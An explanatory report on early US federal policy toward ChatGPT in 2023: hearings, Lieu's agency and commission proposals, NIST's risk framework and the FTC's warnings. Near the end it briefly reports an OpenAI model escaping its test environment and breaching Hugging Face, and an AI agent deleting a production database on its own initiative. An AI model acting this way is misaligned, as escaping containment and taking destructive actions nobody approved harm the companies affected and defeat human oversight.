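# Washington's First Response to ChatGPT, January to March 2023

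## What federal AI policy existed when ChatGPT appeared?

OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released its chatbot ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. Over the following winter, members of Congress, federal agencies and eventually the White House began responding publicly with speeches, hearings, guidance documents and a handful of proposals. The federal government already had a fair amount of AI policy, including a research law, several presidential orders and a long commission report, but nearly all of it concerned what federal agencies should study, buy or use. A company needed no permission to release a chatbot and faced no federal rule specific to AI.

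### ChatGPT and its rivals

ChatGPT is a chatbot that answers typed questions and instructions in ordinary prose and responds to follow-ups. At launch, OpenAI (2022) offered it free as a "research preview", asked users to report problems, and warned that it "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers".

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. In *Try Bard and share your feedback*, two Google executives, Hsiao and Collins (2023), suggested thinking of such a model as a "prediction engine". Given a prompt, it builds a reply one word at a time, choosing from the words likely to follow but not always picking the most likely one. This helps explain its errors, since a likely word may not be a true one. OpenAI then refined the model with the help of human trainers, who wrote sample conversations and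 ranked alternative answers by quality. The company used the rankings to push the model towards the kind of answer the trainers preferred.

Language models are one kind of generative AI, which produces new text, images, audio or video. The Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contrasts generative AI with AI that classifies data, as facial recognition does, or makes decisions, as in an automated vehicle. Federal policy before 2023 mostly addressed AI that classifies or makes decisions.

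Little of ChatGPT's technology was new in November 2022. OpenAI had built the chatbot from a model that finished training early that year. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) attributes the surge in use to technical advances since 2017 and open public access in 2022. Anyone with a browser, including congressional staff, could now try a language model.

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, told a House subcommittee in March that ChatGPT had reached a million users in five days (transcript, House Committee on Oversight and Accountability, *Advances in AI*, 2023). *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023), a data note from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, gives 57 million users by the end of December. *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023) reported an estimate by the investment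 bank UBS of 100 million monthly users in January. TikTok had taken about nine months to reach 100 million, and Instagram two and a half years. The UBS figure is approximate because it was based on an outside firm's web-traffic data, not a count by OpenAI.

Competitors to ChatGPT soon appeared, so anyone in Washington trying to form a view of chatbots faced a subject that changed every few weeks. On 6 February Google's chief executive announced a chatbot named Bard, at first for "trusted testers" only (Pichai, 2023, *An important next step on our AI journey*). The next day Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, in limited preview, using an OpenAI model that Microsoft described as more powerful than ChatGPT (Microsoft, 2023). Bass (2023) reported the launch as an attempt to gain ground on Google in search. OpenAI released its next model, GPT-4, on 14 March (Fortune, 2023). In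 its announcement, *GPT-4*, the company said the model scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor had scored around the bottom 10%, and conceded that GPT-4 still made up facts. Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March.

### Laws, orders and reports before 2023

The United States had no general AI statute in November 2022 and still had none in June 2025, when the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) noted that Congress had enacted neither broad regulatory powers over AI nor prohibitions on it. General laws on consumer protection and discrimination did apply to AI products.

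The Congressional Research Service counted at least 75 bills dealing wholly or partly with AI in the 117th Congress, which sat in 2021 and 2022. Six became law. Some members had also proposed requiring companies to assess the impact of automated decisions in areas such as health care, employment and criminal justice, but Congress did not pass those bills.

The central statute was the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which Congress passed as part of the annual defence bill. It was meant to speed up and coordinate federal spending on AI research, standards and education. In it, Congress instructed the National Science Foundation, which funds university research, to support work on trustworthy AI and build ethics into technical education. It also instructed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards but does not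 regulate, to produce a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The Act's duties fell on federal agencies. *AI Policy Challenges*, from the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, fairly describes federal AI laws of this type as covering "basic study and coordination rather than explicit regulation".

One later law did affect people outside government. In the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, Congress told the National Science Foundation to require ethics statements in research proposals. This requirement applied to scientists seeking federal grants, but not to companies spending their own money.

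Presidents had meanwhile issued orders about the government's own use of AI. The most concrete was the Trump administration's *Executive Order 13960*, dated 3 December 2020. It set out nine principles for agencies that develop, buy or use AI, including that the use be lawful and respect privacy and civil rights. Access Partnership's *President Trump Signs Executive Order to Promote the Use of Trustworthy AI*, a consultancy's client note, points out that the order left out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Other agencies had to draw up inventories of the ways they used AI, as GovCDOIQ's *EO 13960*, a summary of the order, explains. The order applied only inside the government, and a later president could revoke it with a signature. Whether agencies were complying was still in question that winter. Stanford HAI's *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI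 Strategy*, a university white paper on how far the government had carried out its AI mandates, came out on 20 December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT.

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body chaired by Schmidt, in 2018. In its final report, published in March 2021, the commission treated AI largely as a contest with China and urged the government to spend more on research and hire far more technical staff. Its recommendations were not binding, but some of the commission's work entered law in a weaker form in December 2022, when Congress passed the Advancing American AI Act, again within a defence bill. Section 7224, reproduced on the legal reference site CustomsMobile, covers the White House budget office's guidance to agencies on AI. The office's director must "consider" a set of practices the commission had recommended, along with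 the principles of Trump's order, when writing that guidance, but does not have to adopt any of them.

The Biden White House had added the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022. Despite the name, it created no rights that a person could take to court. It set out five principles for automated systems:

- Systems should be safe and effective.
- They should not discriminate.
- They should protect people's data.
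- People should know when a system is in use and how it affects them.
- People should be able to reach a human instead.

The White House described the document as non-binding, and that held for agencies as well as companies.

### What Congress worried about in September 2022

On 29 September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, the research subcommittee of the House science committee held a hearing on AI risk. The transcript, *Trustworthy AI* (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, 2023), shows how members thought about AI just before chatbots dominated the discussion.

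Much of the discussion was about bias. Haley Stevens, the Michigan Democrat who chaired it, opened by citing research showing that AI systems can make biased decisions about credit or housing that harm already disadvantaged communities. Charles Isbell, dean of computing at Georgia Tech, said that most states use automated risk scores at some stage of their criminal justice systems. The scores are supposed to predict whether a person will commit another crime, but they actually predict whether the person will be arrested and convicted again, which can be quite different. If the police already arrest one group more often, its members get higher scores, courts treat them more harshly, and the next round of data seems to confirm the scores. Isbell warned that officials could create this feedback loop without noticing.

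Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, raised facial recognition on police body cameras, which he said misidentifies people of colour, especially women, much more often than others. Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat, worried about governments and businesses using AI to monitor people and influence their behaviour. China came up repeatedly. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, called AI "a race we must win". Two Republicans separately asked NIST's witness, Elham Tabassi, whether China had anything like the framework her agency was drafting, and she knew of nothing similar.

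Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, did bring up generative AI. She pointed out that artists would have to compete with image generators that imitated their style, after developers had trained the software on their work without asking or paying them. Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, raised what he described as an issue for the second half of the century. He asked whether anyone was researching how to stop computers from acquiring general intelligence, self-awareness or a survival instinct. Isbell knew of no large research effort with that aim, and said one reason was that nobody knew how to build such a machine.

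The hearing's exchanges on regulation anticipated the debate of the following spring. McNerney asked Crenshaw whether business would support a federal AI law. Crenshaw replied that it was "premature to get into prescriptive regulation", though the Chamber wanted a national privacy standard. Beyer asked Tabassi whether it was naive to think that AI standards could stay voluntary indefinitely. Tabassi answered that NIST was not a regulator and that organisations would adopt its framework if they found it useful. Beyer accepted this and said the question would ultimately come back to Congress.

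One subcommittee hearing is a small sample, but bills from the period show the same pattern. *Federal Legislative Proposals Pertaining to Generative AI* (2023), a review from IDDP, a George Washington University institute, found that most AI bills in the 117th Congress dealt with opacity and market power, discrimination, privacy, manipulation and harmful content. "Existential risk", meaning threats to human survival, entered the legislative debate in the months after ChatGPT's release.

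### The Congress of January 2023

Republicans had won the House in the November 2022 elections, so in the Congress that took up the question, they had the power to choose House committee chairs and decide what came to a vote there. The Congressional Research Service's *Membership of the 118th Congress* (2023) lists 222 Republicans and 213 Democrats in the House as of 10 March 2023, and 49 Republicans, 48 Democrats and three independents who sided with the Democrats in the Senate. Most bills also need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate. Any binding AI law would therefore have needed substantial support from both parties.

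It would also have needed members who could judge what they were voting on, and few had worked in computing or a related field. Among 541 members and delegates, the service counted nine engineers, two physicists, two chemists, a geologist and six software executives. Its list of less common former jobs includes a software engineer and a computer systems analyst. By contrast, 30% of House members and 51% of senators had law degrees and had practised law. The figures cover occupations, so they miss members who studied a technical subject and then did something else. Legislators also regularly write laws on subjects in which they have no training, relying on staff, agencies and outside witnesses. Because only a few companies could build the technology, many of the best-informed witnesses would come from those companies.

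### Executive action with other origins

Two measures from early 2023 look like responses to ChatGPT if one goes only by their dates. Neither was.

The first was a plan for a national AI research resource, a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers who cannot afford their own. The Biden administration launched a task force on the idea in mid-2021, and *U.S. supremacy in A.I. may hinge on these proposed policies* (Vanian, 2022) covered a set of its recommendations in May 2022. In its final report in January 2023, the task force called for $2.6 billion over six years. Gerald Connolly, a Virginia Democrat, cited that figure at the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's March hearing. The task force could only recommend the funding, which would have to come from Congress.

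The second was Executive Order 14091 on racial equity, which President Biden signed on 16 February. Most of the order had nothing to do with AI, but it gave agencies binding instructions in a few passages to advance equity when they design, buy or use AI, and to protect the public from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unjustified unequal treatment by automated systems. Bias had also been a concern throughout the September hearing.

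### Main events, 23 January to 4 May 2023

- **23 January:** Representative Ted Lieu calls for a federal AI agency in the *New York Times*.
- **26 January:** Lieu introduces a House resolution with text from ChatGPT. NIST publishes version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework.
- **27 February:** The Federal Trade Commission warns companies about exaggerated AI claims.
- **8 March:** House and Senate committees hold hearings on AI.
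- **14 March:** OpenAI releases GPT-4.
- **20 March:** The Federal Trade Commission warns about chatbots, deepfakes and voice clones.
- **4 April:** President Biden discusses AI with his science advisers.
- **11 April:** The Commerce Department asks for public comment on AI accountability.
- **13 April:** Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer announces a framework for AI legislation.
- **4 May:** Vice President Kamala Harris meets the chief executives of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House.

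## What did members of Congress propose, and what did their first hearings tell them?

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat and one of three members of Congress with a computer science degree, called for a federal AI agency in *I'm a Congressman Who Codes. A.I. Freaks Me Out* (Lieu, 2023), published in the *New York Times* on 23 January. On 8 March, a Senate committee and a House subcommittee held AI hearings within hours of each other.

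### Lieu's case for an agency

ChatGPT wrote the op-ed's opening paragraph, and Lieu admitted he was surprised at how well it matched his views. But apart from deepfakes and machine-written essays, his examples of harm involved older kinds of AI. He described a pile-up in a San Francisco tunnel that injured nine people, in which Tesla's self-driving feature had apparently malfunctioned. He also described a New York arena company that used facial recognition to keep out lawyers whose firms were suing it.

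Lieu started from the limits of Congress, writing that it would be "virtually impossible" to pass a separate law for every use of AI. He and his staff had spent more than two years writing a bill on just one use, facial recognition by police, and they still had to build the support to pass it.

Lieu argued that an agency could move faster than Congress, employ experts and reverse its own mistakes. His precedent was the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a specialist agency created to deal with the complicated and poorly understood ways that drugs interact with millions of different bodies. He conceded that Congress would not go from "virtually zero regulation" to an agency in one step, so he promised a bill for a nonpartisan commission to recommend how to structure the agency, which kinds of AI it should regulate and what standards should apply.

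Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, put the opposing case to the Senate committee in March in *Statement for the Record on "Artificial Intelligence: Risks and Opportunities"* (Thierer, 2023). He did not mention Lieu, though he agreed that the technology moves too fast for detailed laws. But he thought events would quickly overtake almost any AI policy, which would presumably include an agency's rules. He wanted the government to apply existing laws before adding new ones, judge systems by their results rather than their design, and use NIST to bring companies and critics together on voluntary practices.

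The two men differ most over permission. Thierer credited America's lead in digital technology partly to entrepreneurs who did not have to ask before trying something new. The FDA, by contrast, generally has to approve a new drug before anyone can sell it. Lieu cited the FDA only to show that Congress can hand a difficult subject to experts, and did not say whether AI companies would need approval too. The comparison is also imprecise because drugs are one class of product, while AI is used in cars, hiring and policing, some of which already have regulators. Thierer wrote that a "vast array" of existing laws could govern algorithms, but he named none, and it is hard to see which would cover a general-purpose model before anyone has put it to a particular use.

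### A resolution and a speech from ChatGPT

Three days after the op-ed, Lieu introduced H.Res. 66. It was a simple House resolution, so it would not have created law even if the House had passed it. Lieu's office published the prompt in *Rep Lieu Introduces First Federal Legislation Ever Written by Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Lieu told ChatGPT "You are Congressman Ted Lieu" and asked it for a "comprehensive" resolution that would back, in general terms, the idea of Congress paying attention to AI.

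The resulting text was as general as the request. The official version, *Expressing support for Congress to focus on artificial intelligence* (2023), opens with four clauses stating that AI could improve lives, that it is advancing rapidly, and that Congress should keep it safe and spread its benefits widely. If passed, it would have declared the House's support for Congress "focusing on AI" to those ends. It does not mention an agency, a commission or even regulation, although the trade publication MeriTalk reported that it would direct the House to look at AI regulation. The resolution had no cosponsors, and LegiScan's *US HR66* lists no action after its referral to the science committee.

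Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat, used ChatGPT that same week to write a one-minute floor speech about a planned bill for a joint AI research centre with Israel. In Roll Call's *Lieu, Auchincloss boldly go where AI so far has not*, he said he meant the speech as "a call to action" and had not given it just to be first. Both exercises showed colleagues how easily the software produced passable political prose, but neither changed the law.

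### What became of Lieu's proposal

Lieu introduced the promised commission bill in June 2023 with Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican, and Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat. The *National AI Commission Act* (2023) provided for 20 commissioners, ten chosen by each party. They would have had a year to recommend a "comprehensive, binding regulatory framework", with an interim report at six months. The bill was less definite about creating an agency than the op-ed, which had the commission working out how to build one. Under the bill the commission would recommend "any governmental structures that may be needed".

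The looser wording may have helped attract support from people who wanted different things. In endorsements included in the press release from Lieu's office (2023), the consumer group Public Citizen welcomed the prospect of a new agency, while the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents technology companies, liked the idea of understanding AI before considering how to regulate it. Sarah Roberts, a UCLA professor interviewed in *Congressman Ted Lieu* (Selvin, 2023), supported the bill but thought it was "so late in the game" and feared that industry would have too much influence over the panel.

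According to LegiScan's *US HB4223*, ten members cosponsored the bill, five from each party, and the House sent it to the science committee. It went no further, and after that Congress ended, AIP's science policy tracker page *National AI Commission Act* still listed only the bill's introduction.

In February 2024 House leaders set up a bipartisan AI task force of 24 members, with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, as chair and Lieu as co-chair. Fox News reported that the task force's report that December backed "a flexible sectoral regulatory framework", which means leaving each existing regulator to handle AI in its own field. The law firm Steptoe's *Summary of the Bipartisan House Task Force Report on Artificial Intelligence* lists an "incremental approach" among the report's other principles. The report's approach was closer to Thierer's position than to Lieu's op-ed. In the *Los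 Angeles Times*, Lieu (2025) nonetheless urged Congress to act on the report, which he called unanimous, and to turn the task force into a select committee that could put witnesses under oath.

By 2026 Lieu was pursuing both consensus measures and binding ones. In April he and Obernolte combined more than 20 bipartisan proposals in the American Leadership in AI Act. "It is not designed to be controversial," Lieu said in CNBC's *AI bill would crack down on deepfake distribution and protect whistleblowers* (2026). The bill includes voluntary standards, research funding and penalties for AI-enabled fraud, according to his office's announcement (2026).

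In July, he and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would go much further. Days earlier, the public had learned that an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to shut them down, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in an emergency, and a company that refused could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

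Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, again used the FDA as a model, this time for its power to order contaminated food off the shelves. The new authority would go to an existing department and apply once a system had become dangerous. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill leaves out incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to third parties. It therefore might not have covered the Hugging Face breach that preceded it, which began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model.

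In late November 2026 the bill was still in committee. House Democrats had just elected Lieu chair of their caucus, and he wanted Congress to pass the bill before the session ended. He was also drafting another bill, on testing, audits and disclosure, and he opposed any federal standard that would stop states from going further.

### The Senate hearing

The hearing of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs opened with a dispute over an absent witness. Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, standing in as the senior Republican, had wanted Jordan Peterson, the Canadian psychologist and author, to testify by video. Gary Peters, the Michigan Democrat who chaired the committee, had refused. The committee's transcript, *Artificial Intelligence: Risks and Opportunities* (2023), records both senators' accounts.

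Johnson said that he had taken over only the previous Thursday, because Rand Paul had a conflicting hearing, and had quickly found a qualified witness. He said that the room was equipped for remote testimony and that late witnesses were common when he was chairman. He called the objections a pretext, suspected "some kind of ideological reason", and said that the majority had no business vetting the minority's witnesses. Peters replied that preparations had begun a month earlier and that Republicans had ignored repeated requests for a witness's name. He said that Peterson's name had arrived at 8 p.m. on Friday, two business days before the hearing. He added that witnesses had appeared in person for well over a year, that staff from both parties interviewed every witness beforehand, and that Peterson could come to a later hearing on the same terms.

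Johnson announced that Republicans would stay away in protest. The transcript lists Rick Scott of Florida as present, but Johnson is the only Republican recorded as speaking. All the questions to the three witnesses therefore came from Democrats and Kyrsten Sinema, an independent. Johnson read out parts of Peterson's written testimony, which warned that AI combined with surveillance could produce a comprehensive tyranny. Peterson wanted strict laws that would ban the use of cameras and make fake digital likenesses of living people "seriously illegal".

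Alexandra Reeve Givens, who ran the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, talked mainly about automated decisions that were already hurting people. A Michigan system had wrongly classified up to 40,000 unemployment claims as fraudulent. The state had taken money from people's wages and bank accounts, and some of them had gone bankrupt. A reporter who answered an automated job interview in German still scored as a 73% match for the company. A faulty hiring tool can harm more applicants than one biased manager because many firms may buy it. Givens asked Congress to make companies analyse and document systems used in high-risk settings, along the lines of the proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act.

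Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, explained why machine learning systems need testing. They derive their rules from data instead of having a person write them, so their developers may not know why a system produces an answer or when it will fail. If a system reads tissue scans for cancer, doctors may be unable to tell a false result from a true one. More data does not necessarily help, since it may contain the same bias. He wanted Congress to write protections like the Blueprint's into law for both companies and government, with independent scrutiny. Asked who should enforce such rules, he suggested the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for the private sector and the White House budget office for federal agencies, and did not call for a new regulator.

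Jason Matheny, president of the research organisation RAND, covered national security. He recommended eight actions:

- The Department of Homeland Security should track AI developments that affect cyberattack and defence.
- NIST, industry and allies should push for international standards that put safety, security and privacy first.
- The government should consider a regulatory framework based on AI's risks and benefits.
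- It should treat the powerful computing hardware used for AI as critical infrastructure, and consider tracking where it goes and what it is used for.
- Intelligence agencies should collect more information on AI work in adversary states.
- Agencies should bring in outside AI experts through short-term and part-time appointments.
- Federal purchasing rules should require safety, security and privacy measures, and techniques such as watermarking to identify AI-generated text and deepfakes.
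- The government should spend more on defences against biological threats.

The hardware proposal was the most novel of these because it would let the government see AI development before a product reached the public. Matheny argued that the hardware could be stolen or subverted. He later said the United States should keep large amounts of computing power away from countries without democratic standards.

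He also urged particular caution about open-sourcing large language models, meaning publishing them so that others can run and modify them. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, replied that open-sourcing was a way to achieve transparency, and the discussion moved on. Publication does let outsiders inspect a model, but its developer can no longer control who uses it. At the House hearing that afternoon, Schmidt, the former Google chief, said that training a model is very expensive but a trained one can run on a laptop, and that he expected terrorists to use the technology.

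### The House hearing

Nancy Mace, the South Carolina Republican who chaired the House cybersecurity subcommittee, opened a hearing by calling for AI that was "ethical, transparent, and beneficial to all of society" and for a clear legal framework to hold companies accountable. She then revealed that ChatGPT had written every word, according to the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's transcript. It is not clear how much of the text she would have defended as her own policy.

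Schmidt, like the commission he had chaired, saw China as the main issue. Beijing had announced that it intended to dominate AI by 2030, and he expected the leading country to build its values into the systems that people would use to learn, work and entertain themselves. He called the competition "a national emergency". Four or five American or British companies had extremely large language models, but so did the Chinese company Baidu, and the largest such model outside a corporation belonged to a Beijing university. He wanted public research money, skilled immigrants and strong American companies, and he wanted Congress only to "work on the edges where you have misuse". This approach would suit the industry in which he had made his career. But he also proposed requiring online platforms to know where content came from, know who their users were, and publish how their algorithms worked.

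Matheny had given the Senate a calmer assessment that morning. He said the United States attracted more foreign scientists than China did and had stronger allies. Each country accounted for about a quarter of the world's research spending, but the United States and its allies together accounted for about 65%.

Aleksander Mądry, a computing professor at MIT, described what he called the AI supply chain. A few companies can afford to train a large model, and many others build products on it, such as a hiring tool that screens CVs using a chatbot's ability to summarise text. If the underlying model has a hidden bias or goes offline, every product built on it may suffer. Combining several companies' systems in one product also makes it harder to audit the product and to decide who is liable for a mistake. This complicates both Lieu's plan and Thierer's, since a regulator that looks only at the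 finished product may miss a fault further up the chain.

Mądry thought the government should begin by asking companies what their algorithms were meant to achieve and how anyone would know whether they had achieved it. Gerald Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said that Congress had barely regulated social media and that he "wouldn't bet the farm" on quick action this time.

Merve Hickok, chair of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group, answered the question in the hearing's title, *Are We Ready for a Tech Revolution?*, by saying, "My brief answer is no." She said the country lacked the laws, public education and government expertise to manage the consequences. She asked Congress to legislate and pressed the White House budget office to issue its overdue rules on federal agencies' use of AI. Schmidt said Europe would lead in regulation "and, therefore, not lead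 in anything else". Hickok argued that companies needed public trust for people to adopt their products, and that many companies were asking for regulatory guidance.

The fourth witness, IBM's Scott Crowder, spoke mostly about quantum computing. Several members were more interested in everyday harms. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, brought up job losses and scams in which callers used AI to imitate a relative's voice. Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, recalled a facial recognition test that had wrongly matched about 28 members of Congress with people who had committed crimes.

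### Briefings and training

Some members were also studying AI outside hearings. Lieu mentioned in his op-ed that Don Beyer, the Virginia Democrat who had questioned NIST the previous September, was working towards a master's degree in machine learning. Lieu led discussions with AI researchers and industry figures as vice chair of the House Democratic caucus, according to his office's *Leadership on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). At the Senate hearing, Venkatasubramanian proposed that Congress revive the Office of Technology Assessment, its former in-house source of technical advice. Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat and former software developer, agreed.

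### Catastrophic risk

Schmidt brought up the *Terminator* films, in which machines try to exterminate humanity. He said people assumed that researchers were building such things, but "we are precisely not working on those things". "Not yet," Mace replied. Schmidt said that they were not likely to. Mace later asked Mądry whether AI could endanger humanity's existence or whether that was "just science fiction". Mądry was also "not too worried" about a *Terminator* scenario. He was more worried about the corrosive effects of companies designing chatbots for profit and maximum adoption, much as they had designed social media.

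The film reference made Mace's question easier to dismiss than it should have been, because a robot uprising is only one way AI might cause a catastrophe. Schmidt himself said that AI could help people make dangerous viruses, and that he could not see how to build reliable defences for a war fought faster than humans could make decisions.

Peters asked the Senate witnesses a similar question about artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-like abilities. Givens would not predict when it might arrive. Venkatasubramanian said it did not worry him. He argued that if a faulty system sends someone to jail, the injustice is the same however advanced the system is, so rules for today's harms should also work for later technology. Matheny said he did not know how close artificial general intelligence was, but that independent testing and control of the hardware supply chain made sense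 either way.

Venkatasubramanian's argument works well for systems that make bad decisions about people, but less well for Matheny's main examples, in which a system does exactly what a malicious user wants. Because language models can write code, many more people might become able to carry out cyberattacks that only governments could manage before. AI could also speed up the design of pathogens more dangerous than any found in nature. A model could pass every test for accuracy and discrimination and still be useful for either purpose. Matheny acknowledged that the same tools would help cyber defenders, and he did not know whether attackers or defenders would stay ahead.

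Mace closed the House hearing by predicting that AI would be "programming AI" by March 2028, five years later, if it was not doing so already. In August 2026 Lieu described OpenAI agents that had worked together during the Hugging Face breach, sharing information about security flaws and successful attacks. He also cited a case from that April, in which an AI agent deleted a software company's entire production database after deciding on its own to fix a login problem. Both cases show AI systems acting on other software without a person approving each step, less than three and a half years after Mace's forecast. They don't settle the forecast, because none of the agents was building a new AI model.

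## What could NIST and the Federal Trade Commission do under existing law?

NIST could only publish advice, though it had some nearly ready when ChatGPT appeared. The FTC could sue companies, but only for breaking general consumer protection and competition laws, which Congress had written without considering AI.

### NIST's framework

NIST published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT's release. The timing was a coincidence, since Congress had ordered the framework in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. Nextgov's *NIST Debuts Long-Anticipated AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) described it as the end of an 18-month project. Before publishing it, NIST held three workshops and collected public comments on a concept paper and two drafts.

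In NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), risk combines how likely an event is with how serious its consequences would be. The agency listed seven characteristics of trustworthy AI:

- **Valid and reliable:** the system does what its makers intended, and keeps doing it.
- **Safe:** it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment.
- **Secure and resilient:** it resists attacks and can recover from unexpected events.
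- **Accountable and transparent:** people can get information about the system, and someone answers for its results.
- **Explainable and interpretable:** people can learn how it works and what its output means.
- **Privacy-enhanced:** it protects personal data and people's control over it.
- **Fair, with harmful bias managed:** its makers look for bias, including bias that nobody intended, and reduce it.

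These aims can conflict. Techniques that protect privacy, for example, can make a system less accurate when data is scarce. NIST left each organisation to settle such conflicts and decide how much risk to accept.

The practical half of the framework has four functions, called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Suppose a retailer licenses a language model like ChatGPT's to answer customers' questions about orders and refunds.

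Under Govern, the retailer would decide who is responsible before turning on the assistant. A senior executive would be accountable for the risks, and the retailer would set how much risk it could tolerate. Since another company built the model, the retailer would also need a fallback in case the supplier's system failed.

Map covers the particular use, so the retailer would write down what the assistant is for, who will use it, what information it will lack and when an employee should take over. A model trained months ago, for example, will not have information about last week's change to the refund policy. Some customers will also type in their card numbers. After this stage, the retailer should know enough to make a first decision about whether to go ahead.

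Under Measure, the retailer would test the assistant in conditions close to real use. Testers might ask it several hundred refund questions and count the wrong answers, try to extract another customer's details, or check whether people who write in imperfect English get worse replies. NIST wanted people who had not built the system to help assess it, and wanted organisations to record the risks they could not measure.

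Under Manage, the retailer acts on the results. If the assistant generates made-up refund terms, the retailer could limit it to quoting the published policy, send refund questions to staff or abandon the project. The retailer should also consider whether a tool without AI, such as a searchable help page, would be enough. After launch, it would track errors and complaints, watch for changes in the supplier's model and keep a way to turn the assistant off.

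Two retailers could do all this and reach opposite decisions, because NIST set no acceptable rate of wrong answers. It advised that development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" if the risks were unacceptable, for instance because severe harm was already occurring. But unless another law applied, the company running the system would decide whether the risks were unacceptable. NIST also said the framework was not a checklist and that organisations could choose the parts they wanted.

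### Generative AI and the voluntary approach

Version 1.0 has very little on generative AI. NIST listed "generative models" as a type of system a company might use, and suggested large language models as a subject for a later supplement. In an appendix, it said that earlier guidance could not "confront the challenging risks related to generative AI", but did not explain those risks. The retailer would find general advice on accuracy but nothing about chatbots making up facts.

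The more basic criticism was that nobody had to use the framework. Nextgov reported that organisations would face no penalties for ignoring it and get no rewards for adopting it, and Lieu pointed out in his op-ed that NIST's suggestions were nonbinding. NIST conceded that using the framework would not, on its own, give organisations the right incentives. This matters most when the harm falls on someone other than the company taking the risk. A retailer has good reason to stop its assistant from inventing refunds, since it may have to pay them, but a developer has much less to lose if its model helps strangers write fraudulent emails.

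There was still a reasonable case for a voluntary guide. NIST had no authority to issue anything else, and methods for measuring AI risks were too immature for precise rules. NIST acknowledged that experts had not agreed on reliable measurements, and warned that companies could game the existing ones. A common vocabulary would help companies that wanted to behave well and, later, any regulator. Navrina Singh, chief executive of the AI governance company Credo AI, said at the launch that most of her customers were looking for a way to put responsible AI into practice, according to Nextgov. Her company had a commercial interest in that demand. The Republican chair and the senior Democrat of the House science committee both sent messages of support for the launch, and witnesses at the March hearings praised the framework.

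NIST filled the generative AI gap on 26 July 2024, almost 20 months after ChatGPT's release, with a supplement called the Generative AI Profile. The profile is also voluntary. It covers 12 risks, including "confabulation", NIST's term for confidently stated falsehoods, and suggests just over 200 actions.

In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and climate change from the framework, according to a NIST notice above the web version of the framework's *Executive Summary* (2023). One part of Govern in version 1.0 does call for workforce diversity, equity and inclusion. The words "misinformation" and "climate change" do not appear in that version, though it advises assessing the environmental impact of training and running models. The 2024 profile does mention misinformation.

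In 2026 NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page still described version 1.0 as "being revised". On 7 April the agency began another supplement, for operators of critical infrastructure, with a concept note.

### Section 5 and the warning about AI claims

Unlike NIST, the FTC had enforcement powers. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", whatever technology a company uses. In *The FTC Is Regulating AI*, a law firm's analysis, DiResta and Sherman (2023) wrote that, in the commission's view, its usual principles on deception and unfairness applied to AI too.

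Unfairness and deception have separate legal tests. A practice is deceptive if a claim or omission is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters. The retailer would be at risk if it advertised that its assistant never made mistakes, because it would have no reasonable basis for the claim.

A practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

- It causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
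- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
- Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

The FTC can use this second test against a company that has not lied, but it has to show actual or likely injury and weigh that injury against the product's benefits.

The commission usually applies both tests after a product is on sale. It investigates, and if it has reason to believe that a company broke the law, it can bring a case before an administrative judge or in federal court. It generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5 alone, but violating a resulting order can lead to large fines.

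On 27 February 2023 the FTC published a blog post by Michael Atleson, a staff attorney in its advertising division, as Fox Business' *FTC threatens to go after businesses that overhype AI claims* reported. In the FTC's *Keep your AI claims in check*, Atleson called AI a "hot" marketing term that some advertisers would be unable to resist abusing. He asked companies four questions:

- **Are you exaggerating what the product can do?** A claim needs scientific support. It is also deceptive if it holds only for certain users or conditions.
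- **Are you promising that it beats a product without AI?** That comparison needs proof, and a company that cannot get the proof should not make the claim.
- **Are you aware of the risks?** A company should know the reasonably foreseeable ones before it starts selling. If something goes wrong, it cannot simply blame the developer who supplied the technology or plead that the system is a "black box".
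- **Does the product use AI at all?** FTC technologists can look inside it and check. Using an AI tool while developing a product does not put AI in the product.

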